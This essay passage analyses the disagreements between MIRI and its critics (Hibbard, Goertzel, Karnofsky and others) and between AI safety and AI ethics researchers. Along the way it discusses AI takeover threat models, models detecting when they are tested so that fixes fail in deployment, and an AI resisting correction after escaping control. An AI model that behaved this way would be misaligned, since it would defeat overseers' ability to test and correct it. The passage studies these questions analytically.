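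Nobody could accept everything on both sides, though. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers must get alignment right before AI can overpower them, and will have only one try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They argue that people will notice and fix problems during that period. They point out that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing them, finding faults and patching them.

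Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of that history, because they expect patches to work on an AI that is too weak to resist. To test the disagreement before it is too late, the two sides would need to make different predictions about the years before AI can resist. S.K. suspects that today's best models already detect when somebody is testing them, so each side could start by forecasting how often fixes that work in testing will fail once the model is in use, and whether that will happen more often as models improve.

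## The critics of Friendly AI research, case by case

Two months before Dai posted his list, Yudkowsky had noticed the same pattern. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he complained that Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Bill Hibbard had all called it silly to pursue Friendly AI when the solution was obviously X, "for various different X". He asked for some patience because the institute could not answer every proposal that somebody found obvious. A critic who says "you should be doing X" may reject something the institute believes, or may only prefer X. These critics vary a good deal, and some did both.

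### Hibbard and the owners of the computers

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the politics of Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and he also thought they were unnecessary. The most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, he reasoned, and those researchers were the most likely to handle Friendliness well.

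Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, answered that the owners of the most powerful AIs, not the researchers, would choose the AIs' goals. Somebody might have the breakthrough idea at a $5,000 desktop computer, but the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers. Corporations would have their AIs pursue profit, and governments would have theirs pursue political or military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everybody else, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

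The institute replied by asking him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he wrote one. Goertzel suggested that much of the argument depended on how quickly the Singularity would happen. That seems right, because an agency that inspects laboratories once a year would be useless if an AI went from promising to unstoppable in a week, but it would have time to learn from its mistakes if the change took twenty years.

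Hibbard and Yudkowsky held incompatible views on whether regulation was necessary and whether the cleverest researchers would decide what AI wants. But Hibbard's politics didn't conflict with the research. He also complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined, so a rich company could define them to suit itself. Under the institute's definition, an AI could only work out what friendliness meant after it had become superintelligent, and until then it would rely on values its programmers picked. Someone with these complaints should want the definitions finished. Hibbard's agency would want that too, because its inspectors could hardly enforce a rule as vague as "be friendly".

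Hibbard also objected that the institute treated intelligence as a matter of Bayesian reasoning and neglected learning from the senses and from reward. This is a factual dispute about how minds work, which no law could settle.

### Goertzel and the Scary Idea

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, rejected the claim that an AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably destroy us. He did not dispute the much weaker claim that AGI might threaten human existence. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the "Scary Idea", so he put one together himself.

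The argument Goertzel reconstructed has two main steps. First, an advanced AGI built without a provably Friendly design will probably have a "hard takeoff", becoming superhuman too fast for people to react. Second, its mind will probably fit too poorly with complex, fragile human values for people to survive. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them.

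A reader can accept both premises and still doubt that the outcome is probable. If "probably" means 70% each time, the chance that both steps happen is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. That is slightly less likely than not, though it would still be an appalling risk.

Users of LessWrong argued at length about whether a superhuman AI would have any reason to keep people around. One of them argued from comparative advantage that an AI that did everything better than humans could still gain by leaving some of the work to them. Vladimir Nesov pointed out the flaw, which is that a powerful AI could gain more by taking people apart and building something more efficient. If ignoring us is worth 0 to the AI, trading with us is worth 5 and using our atoms is worth 8, then the gains from trade won't save us. The commenter conceded that the argument fails if the AI has this option.

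Goertzel's objection contradicts the institute on a question of fact, because he gave a low probability to something it considered likely. It also leads to a disagreement about sign, over building AGI rather than over Friendly AI research. By the institute's reasoning, someone who finished an AGI before anybody had worked out Friendliness would probably kill everyone, whereas Goertzel thought the work was worth doing. Dai could have given private_messaging a better example by comparing Goertzel with Karnofsky, another critic of the institute, who thought that building AGI as an agent was far more dangerous than building it as a tool. Goertzel was apparently working on the kind of AGI that Karnofsky feared.

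### Legg, Wang and the question of doing it beforehand

As a LessWrong commenter recalled in 2010, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought it was impractical to formalise friendliness before anybody had built some form of AGI. The commenter had not seen the institute give a good argument to the contrary.

One respondent suspected that Legg was right. They thought the problem was too hard to get right and that we would probably all die, but that we were even more likely to die if some fool invented AGI before anyone had a proven theory. So someone can fully accept Legg's claim and still want the institute to keep trying.

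Another reply distinguished the first AGI from the first AGI that rapidly improves itself. Researchers might need to study a roughly human-level machine before they could formalise anything, and still have to finish that work before anyone built a rapidly self-improving one. If Legg meant the first AGI and the institute meant the first rapidly self-improving one, both could be right.

The commenter who had raised Legg's objection then wrote out what the two sides would have to disagree about. Let F be the plan of formalising friendliness first and O the most promising other plan. A plan's chance of success is the chance that its followers win the race to build a powerful AI, multiplied by the chance that the AI turns out well if they do. So O is better if

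P(win | O) × P(good | win, O) > P(win | F) × P(good | win, F).

The commenter thought that careful formalisers were many orders of magnitude less likely to win the race, and that O had more than a 1% chance of turning out well if its followers won. With milder, invented numbers, if F has a 0.1% chance of winning and a 90% chance of turning out well if it wins, it succeeds 0.09% of the time. If O has a 20% chance of winning and a 1% chance of then turning out well, it succeeds 0.2% of the time and is the better plan. But if O's chance of turning out well is only 0.1%, it succeeds 0.02% of the time, and F is better. So someone can agree with Legg that formalising friendliness is nearly hopeless and still rank it first, if they think everything else is even less likely to succeed.

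*MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which set out the institute's plans after it changed its name, argues more modestly that researchers can make progress now on foundations that will make AI systems easier to align later. Legg could agree with that, because his objection applies only to people who expected to have the whole theory ready before any AGI existed.

Pei Wang, who discussed AGI with Muehlhauser in 2012, thought an AGI's behaviour would depend on its experience as well as its design, so people would have to educate it. A reader summed up his view as "there's nothing you can do about it", after granting that AI was extremely dangerous. Another reader asked, "Is that really a disagreement?" This reader said that even if the institute could contribute nothing, AGI researchers could help by not pushing ahead. Whether the institute was irrelevant was a separate question from whether planning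 for safety was irrelevant.

Whom the summary contradicts depends on who "you" means, as a third reader noticed. If "you" means the institute, the summary contradicts the institute, which was asking for money on the grounds that it could do something. The disagreement would then be about the size of the benefit, which one side puts at zero. If "you" means everybody, the summary also contradicts Wang, who thought an AGI's teachers would have a great deal of influence over it.

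Wang actually disagreed with the institute about how far an AGI's original design determines what it will do. That is a factual question, but probably one of degree, because someone also has to design how the machine learns from its teachers.

### Karnofsky on the danger of a Friendly AI

Karnofsky's first objection in 2012 was that an AGI set to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the institute built one with a safety argument it believed was airtight, and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would be the world's largest bet on an untested theory. He cited Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

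The obvious reply, made in the comments on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, is that Friendliness is hard, but not trying almost certainly produces an unfriendly AI. If a careful project has a 10% chance of ending well and a careless one has 1%, a donor can accept Karnofsky's estimate and still fund the careful project.

But this reply treats all failures as equally bad. Other commenters worried about an AI that did something worse than kill everybody, such as keep people alive in misery. One of them thought the easiest way to build such an AI was to aim for a Friendly AI and "get the sign of something wrong". If a good outcome scores +100, extinction 0 and misery −1,000, then a careless project with a 1% chance of a good outcome, and otherwise extinction, is worth 1. A careful project with a 10% chance of a good outcome and a 1% chance of misery is worth 10 − 10, or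 0. If the chance of misery is 0.5%, the careful project is worth 5, which is better than the careless one. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance, so two people could agree with Karnofsky about everything else and still disagree about whether to attempt Friendly AI because their guesses differ by half a percentage point.

However, Karnofsky preferred not to switch on any AI of this kind, carefully built or not, and thought there was a safer way to get the benefits. His first objection is therefore only as strong as the case for that alternative.

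### Tool AI

His alternative was the "tool", which displays its advice and leaves people to act on it. He also answered the usual objections in advance. He argued that a tool would not have to gather information itself, because it could work from the data it already had and recommend what to collect next. Some people might still build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought anyone that reckless would not stop to use a theory of Friendliness either, and the world would then need security measures to prevent people from launching dangerous agents.

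Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to write as a program. In one of his examples, adapted from a commenter, a patient asks an AI how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. An AI that scored its answers by their results might choose this one, even though it only displayed text.

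People would also struggle to check the tool's advice. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody could confirm that the protein would work by reading the sequence. A tool capable enough to be useful might also need dangerous abilities. Yudkowsky pointed out that computer scientists took about thirty years to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in twenty moves, and that they had to invent new methods and write new programs to do it. A planner that could beat human experts at problems like this would also need to be able to do original computer science.

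He also denied that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person approving each change. Asking a person is often too slow or not worth the trouble.

The two men did not disagree about everything, though.

| Question | Karnofsky | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tool much safer than an agent? | Yes | Much less than it sounds |
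| Would a working tool make Friendliness research irrelevant? | Probably | No, building one takes mostly the same skills |
| Is AGI likely to be a tool by default? | Yes | No, most software acts without asking |
| Should the institute already have discussed tools? | Yes | Not before many other people's proposals |
| Is some kind of tool the best plan in the end? | Probably | Possibly |

They contradict each other in the first three rows. The fourth is mainly about priorities, since Yudkowsky agreed that the idea deserved an answer and denied only that leaving it until 2012 was negligent. They hardly disagree in the last row. Yudkowsky said repeatedly that he was not ruling the tool out, and Muehlhauser added that working out which approach was best was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job. Most of the argument is therefore not about tools versus agents.

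The second row mattered most to donors. Jaan Tallinn had not disputed the point in his emails with Karnofsky, but Yudkowsky explicitly denied it. If Yudkowsky was right, someone convinced by the case for tool AI still had a reason to fund the institute.

AI has since developed in ways that count against both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. The first widely used general AI systems mostly answered questions, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture. But companies soon connected the same models to browsers and computers and had them carry out long tasks alone, because checking each step takes up a person's time, which is roughly the reason Yudkowsky gave. The models also turned out to be hard to inspect, and Karnofsky had counted on people being able to see a tool's reasoning.

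Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, announced that he now took the risks of AI much more seriously, and he gave the details in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012, he had supposed that experts ignored the institute because they knew of a strong argument against it, and his best guess was that it concerned tools. Then Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute, and AI researchers responded to it without using the tool argument. Karnofsky concluded that the experts had no such argument after all. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and thought it might make agents easier to build than tools. He did not give up on tools, but he now thought they were more likely to prove infeasible.

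### One critic, two kinds of objection

In his 2012 answer to the institute's replies, Karnofsky also wrote that most of his disagreements with its staff were about how broad its mission should be and how high a standard donors should hold it to. Those disagreements could have led him to send the money elsewhere even if he had agreed with the staff on every technical question.

Karnofsky singled out tool AI as different because both sides were making strong claims about it. If he was right, the institute was promoting a more dangerous way to build AGI than ordinary software development, so the two sides disagreed about whether its work reduced or increased risk. Whether he "really disagreed" with the institute depends on which issue is meant.

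In a phone call a year earlier, Karnofsky, Tallinn and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had expressed three different views of the research within a few minutes. Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky answered that people who know so little about bombs are not helping the bomb squad and should do something else. Amodei said that the actions we associate with defusing the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off. Tallinn expected the work to help, Karnofsky expected it to make almost no difference, and Amodei thought it might do harm. This is close to the disagreement about sign that private_messaging wanted, but not quite the same, because Amodei only raised the possibility of harm.

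### What Steinhardt and Amodei disputed in 2013

The institute, now called MIRI, turned to technical research in 2013. Karnofsky kept hearing that its strategy was bad and wanted to know what the strategy was, so he arranged a meeting with its leaders that year. He brought Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, whom Open Philanthropy describes as two of its science advisers in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. MIRI (2014) released the transcript, which is unusually useful because the visitors said exactly what they disagreed with.

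Steinhardt doubted that AI researchers generally accepted the importance of "reflection", a system's reasoning about itself. He also wasn't sure that mathematicians, whom MIRI was trying to recruit, had the best skills for the job. And he was less convinced than MIRI that developers had to build safety in from the beginning. He thought that the more technical safety work researchers had done, the later developers could add safety to a system.

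Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a general vision system inside a Friendly AI if Google had built it by statistical learning and nobody fully understood how it recognised things. Amodei seemed to expect him to refuse, but Yudkowsky said he was basically happy to, provided that the learning method was well understood and the system only formed beliefs about what it saw. He wanted more rigour for the parts that choose actions, and above all for any part that rewrites the AI's own code, where an error could permanently change what the AI was trying to do.

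They disagreed much less about vision than Amodei had thought. The remaining disagreement was about testing. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only for cases drawn from the same source as the tests. If you draw from a barrel a thousand times without a failure, you can be fairly confident about the next draw from that barrel. But an AI that has become superintelligent is in a situation that none of its tests covered. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how suddenly a well-made system would break. He said that brains don't have a single part that makes all the decisions, and that they keep working after losing pieces. Yudkowsky answered that brains break all the time, and that people can't edit their own code.

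This is about as clear a factual disagreement as the field has produced, and it also explains a difference in priorities. Researchers who expect good behaviour in tests to carry over to much more powerful systems will want to study existing systems, while those who don't will want a theory first.

### Open Philanthropy funds research it doubts

By 2016, Open Philanthropy was considering MIRI for a grant. The reviewers concentrated on "Agent Foundations", MIRI's attempt to find the principles of a reliable reasoner. Its largest part was "highly reliable agent design", which aims for a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision-making. Rice and Manheim call it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022).

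Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work so difficult to evaluate that it set up a review of five papers and results that MIRI had picked as among its best recent work. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the technical advisers thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks compared with other research directions. They also agreed that the agenda was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a vast scale, arrived within twenty years through deep learning. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced today's leading systems.

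Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. Its reasons included MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem and the chance that the research would improve. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced another $3.75 million over three years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million over two years, seeing much the same pros and cons as before. In total, it gave about $6.9 million to an organisation whose research it doubted. People don't usually fund a project they think is harmful, so the disagreement was about how high a priority the research was and how much support it deserved.

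Some of this may not have been disagreement. The advisers' conclusion about deep learning is conditional, and at the 2013 meeting Muehlhauser had said that the fastest route to AGI was probably some "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower methods. Yudkowsky said at the same meeting that he had never had much hope of handing results to a random AGI project about to destroy the world. He was hoping for a project that had taken safety seriously from the start. Both men could have accepted the advisers' conditional conclusion, but they would have added that a deep-learning AGI was exactly what they feared.

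Speaking for himself in 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, agreed with MIRI that existing theories of reasoning were incomplete and that mistakes in powerful AI could do serious harm. But he doubted that a better theory of agents was the way to prevent those mistakes, and saw more promise in training AI to reason as people do. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, was already working along those lines, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to an explanation of why he and MIRI had chosen different directions.

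A commenter on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* responded by quoting the researcher Victoria Krakovna, who argued that MIRI's work is useful even if it is controversial. It rests on assumptions that other groups are not exploring, so it helps cover more possibilities.

The argument is sound, but it still depends on estimating how likely MIRI was to succeed, which the reviewers had found difficult. Suppose one team pursuing Christiano's approach has a 20% chance of solving the problem, and a second team would raise this to 22%. If MIRI's approach has a 3% chance, independent of whether Christiano's succeeds, funding MIRI instead of the second team raises the total to 1 − 0.8 × 0.97, or 22.4%. Dewey could therefore rate MIRI's approach far below Christiano's and still give it the next grant. But if MIRI's chance were 2%, the total would be only 21.6%, and the second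 team would be the better choice.

### Too much attention to one danger

That same year, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum complained more generally that AI safety was receiving too much attention compared with other questions about the future. The essay focused on worlds with many powerful agents, where economic competition or an arms race might slowly destroy what people value even if every AI did as its owner wished. As a sign of neglect, the writer noted that *Superintelligence* had 319 reviews on Amazon, while *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a society of uploaded minds, had 30.

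The writer said that AI safety work still had value and asked where additional effort would do the most good. Someone could accept this point about marginal value while working on alignment full-time, just as billswift could welcome Friendly AI research and still want people to try other things.

The essay rested on the factual premise that a single AI taking over the world was not the most likely outcome. The person who wrote the longest reply also expected many superintelligent systems, but thought this made alignment no less important. They argued that if companies and armies were under pressure to adopt powerful AI quickly, nobody could wait until it was safe, so the arms race was a reason to do alignment research. Rejecting the premise would apparently have changed the essay writer's conclusion, but not the respondent's.

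They may also have meant different things by "alignment". The reply took it to cover most of the failures that the essay recommended studying instead. If so, the two could have agreed on a list of research questions and argued only about what to call it. They did have a factual disagreement about evolution, but it has little to do with the complaint about attention. The essay suggested that competition would gradually remove the things we care about. The reply held that competition mainly favours patient agents that want resources, which could have almost any long-term values.

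### How MIRI gave up on solving it first

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of technical work, most of which it kept private, and at the end of 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed. By the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Practically A Book Review*, AI safety had become a respectable field. Major companies and universities had teams working on it, and these teams reported slow but encouraging progress. Yudkowsky thought the problem was harder than any of them believed and that their solutions would fail.

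In January 2024, MIRI said it would put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought the alignment field as a whole was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that ChatGPT and its successors had made the public and politicians more willing to listen. The remaining Agent Foundations researchers left that year. MIRI's main demand is now a worldwide halt to frontier AI.

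Several of MIRI's old critics are now on the other side of that demand. Amodei's company builds frontier AI, and Karnofsky joined it in 2025. Legg is chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. Goertzel is still trying to build AGI and still rejects MIRI's argument. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, still funds technical safety research. Karnofsky once worried that MIRI was making a catastrophe more likely, and MIRI now thinks this of his employer. Their disagreement about which work raises the risk and which lowers it is much more obvious than it was in 2012.

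### Too late, or the wrong kind of research?

MIRI now agrees with the critics who said Friendly AI research would not succeed in time. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong gave this prediction as his reason for exploring other routes. But the prediction was never very distinctive, since Nesov agreed with Armstrong about it and Muehlhauser had listed several ways the plan could fail.

If a supporter gave the programme a 10% chance of success and a critic gave it 1%, its failure favours the critic by a factor of only 99/90, or 1.1. The factor would be about 2 against someone who had given it a 50% chance. The deadline also hasn't strictly passed, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. We have only MIRI's own judgement that it won't finish first. The people making that judgement are well informed, but these critics have long doubted their judgement about AI.

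Other critics thought MIRI was doing the wrong kind of research. If the aim was to influence the systems people actually build, they were right, and their case is stronger than MIRI's stated reasons suggest. Deep learning did become the main route to powerful AI, well within the twenty years that Open Philanthropy's advisers had in mind. Companies now train their models with little use of theories of ideal agents, and rely heavily on techniques that Christiano and others developed.

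MIRI would answer that it was trying instead to make AI safe after it becomes smarter than people. It expects the methods that work on today's models to fail at that point. MIRI did not concede that Christiano or Steinhardt had the better approach when it changed strategy, because the reason it gave applies to their research as much as to its own. The advisers only claimed that other directions had more potential, which could be true even if every direction falls short. We won't know whether today's methods fall short until someone tests them on an AI that could defeat them.

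Hibbard's criticism may have held up best. He said in 2003 that the owners of enormous computers would decide what AI was for, and that only governments could restrain them. MIRI at first thought regulation would be unworkable and unnecessary, but now agrees that governments have to act. It may not have become much more confident in Congress. Someone who gives regulation a 5% chance of working will still turn to it after deciding that research has a 1% chance, so MIRI may have changed only how it ranks the two. And Hibbard wanted regulators to make sure that AI served everybody, whereas MIRI wants them to stop anyone from building it.

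## Two present-day disputes examined

Researchers who study the harm AI already does now commonly share Hibbard's worry that the owners of powerful AI would use it for profit and power. Many of them are impatient with talk of human extinction, while some people who worry about extinction think it matters far more than any other problem. Both groups want AI companies to be more careful, so outsiders may not see what they disagree about.

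### The case for each side

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects complaints from people who want more attention for present harms. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, for example, wants to concentrate on known problems, including misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. The best argument for doing so is probably that people working on these problems can see whether they are succeeding. If a company's hiring software rejects qualified women, researchers can count the rejections, change the software and count again, which they can't do with a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

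Work on familiar problems might also be the best protection against unfamiliar ones. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument that AI can cause a disaster only in combination with human failings, such as careless design or weak regulation, and that society has little need for separate research on superintelligence because it already has good reasons to correct those failings. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction could accept this argument. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the possible disasters to find out which failings matter most.

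The best argument on the other side, and the one behind Friendly AI research, is that people may get no second chance. A company can fix its hiring software after somebody complains, but an AI that has escaped human control might resist any attempt to fix it. Some of the danger is also concrete. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI system for designing medicines could easily generate thousands of possible chemical weapons.

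One person could accept both cases and still have to decide where to work. But some of the people involved contradict each other. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

People often say that one group works on "near-term" issues and the other on "long-term" ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels mix up four different choices:

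- capabilities: whether to study today's AI or much more advanced systems;
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future;
- certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- extremity: whether to study effects of every size or mainly the very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and a researcher can be near the present on one and far from it on another. For example, today's applications that rely on large amounts of data might permanently change what people expect to keep private, which would be a long-term impact of near-term capabilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their research in roughly this area. They think the field has neglected it, partly because it belongs to neither camp.

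Under one definition they quote, near-term issues are those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues are those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. A slow harm from today's AI that nobody has noticed yet would fit neither category.

The labels can also hide what people are arguing about. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni attacked Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited a survey to suggest that experts didn't expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on when it would arrive. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom differed more on how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now.

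The disagreement seems to be about more than the date, though the date matters too. Suppose Bostrom and Etzioni both expected superhuman AI in fifty years. If Bostrom thought the safety problem would take forty years to solve, he would want to start almost at once. Etzioni could still prefer to wait, either because he thought ten years' work would be enough or because he thought nobody could make progress yet. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, took the second view when he compared worrying about advanced AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That is a claim about tractability, and somebody could disprove it by doing useful work.

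Other differences would remain no matter how much evidence we had about AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of someone who believes we should help the worst-off members of society first. That person will probably study AI's effects on social justice whatever they think about superintelligence. Someone who gives equal weight to people not yet born may choose differently, even if the two agree on every forecast.

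### How a distraction becomes a harm

The argument that extinction research distracts from present harms gives researchers a reason to want it stopped, which a mere preference for studying bias does not. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published in 2024, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* as urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument has four premises about the effects of talking about existential risk: it attracts hype and investment; it helps technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they argue for regulating themselves; it lets companies steer the public conversation towards future dangers; and it leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The conclusion is that such talk distracts people from the harm AI is doing today.

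If a millionaire funds extinction research instead of buying a yacht, a critic who thinks only that bias research would be a better use of the money should still be glad. But if the research leads to headlines, and the headlines take up time that politicians would have spent on bias, the critic may prefer the yacht. The critic then thinks the research does net harm, which is a disagreement about its effects and no longer just a difference in priorities.

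Let *c* be the direct benefit of one unit of work on catastrophic risk, *p* the benefit of one unit of work on present harms, and *d* the number of units of work on present harms that each unit of work on catastrophic risk displaces. The net benefit of a unit of work on catastrophic risk is then *c* − *dp*. Suppose a critic puts *c* at 0.2 and *p* at 1. The net benefit is 0.1 if *d* is 0.1, but −0.3 if *d* is 0.5. If warnings about extinction make politicians take more interest in AI generally, *d* is negative and the work helps both causes.

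Two people can agree on how much each kind of research is worth and still disagree about whether one kind should exist. The argument about distraction also works in the other direction. Anyone who thinks catastrophe matters far more could complain that news about biased software distracts politicians from the risk of extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that there is much displacement, though they accept that there could be some distraction. They think ChatGPT explains the boom in investment better than talk of doom does. They also point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This counts against the claim that politicians think only about the future, but one governor's decisions can't show what happened elsewhere. One of Swoboda's coauthors, Risto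 Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

### Ten thousand people read the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

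Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

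| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran (*p* = 0.051). It did not reappear in the third experiment. After the same correction, the only significant figure in the table is the increase of 0.18. In the third experiment, participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

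This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias. But ratings don't have a fixed total, as budgets do. A participant can give both risks a 10, while a minister who has time for only one of two meetings has to cancel the other. The participants also came from an online survey panel, and most probably don't control research grants or write laws. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments therefore provide little evidence about *d* when it concerns money or legislation.

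Measuring that would require estimating what funders and legislators would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that comes closer to such an estimate. It found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding. This rules out a collapse but not distraction, because ChatGPT was raising interest in every aspect of AI at the time, and interest in ethics might have grown faster without the talk of doom.

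### Who writes papers with whom

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also have limited time, and they seldom spend it together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords, and then a language model, to pick out 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics. They assigned a paper to one field if it matched only that field's keywords. The safety list includes "oracle AI" and "tool AI", ideas that Armstrong and Karnofsky were promoting in 2012.

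They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They also counted how many pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. The share was 16.9%, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random.

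Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With random labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors link almost everybody. Just over half of the authors they mapped used keywords from both lists across their papers, so the two communities overlap more than the 58.0% figure alone would lead one to expect.

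Researchers can have reasons other than disagreement for not writing papers together. The mathematician and the engineer who sensibly chose different projects might never write one together, for example. Safety researchers often attack a model to see how it fails, while ethics researchers more often audit how a system affects the people it is used on, and these jobs take different training. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the split comes from the distraction argument and from safety researchers' complaint that ethics researchers' calls for justice are too vague for engineers to use. They may be right, but we can't tell from a list of co-authors why researchers did or didn't work together.

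It also can't show that either field took money or influence from the other. The collection contains 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, which is compatible with fierce competition for grants or none. Roytburg and Miller see the same split in policy, where a major international report on AI safety largely left out bias and UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics left out long-term catastrophe. But this difference in coverage doesn't show that either subject displaced the other.

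### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on why

The two groups could work together without settling any of this. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend using an "incompletely theorized agreement", a concept from constitutional law in which people support the same measure for different reasons without trying to resolve those differences. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. They think the method suits cases where people need to act soon and are unlikely to resolve their disagreement in time.

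Military AI is one of their examples, and campaigners from both groups have already worked together on it. Another is restricting tools that let governments or companies shape what people see and believe. Someone worried about the present may object to surveillance, while someone worried about the distant future may fear that a regime could use such tools to impose its values forever, so both could support the same law.

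This also avoids some of the competition for attention, because one parliamentary hearing can serve both causes. Stix and Maas think public quarrels also do harm themselves, since politicians may start to treat the experts as rival interest groups. They contrast the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose public feud produced a caricature of their field, with the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists mostly agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

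Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can be brittle. If the two sides haven't discussed their reasons, they don't know which change in AI would make one of them withdraw. They might also settle on a policy too early, when a longer argument would have led them to a better one. Or they might agree only on a slogan such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements to name particular measures, such as certifying AI products only if they pass specified safety tests.

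### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

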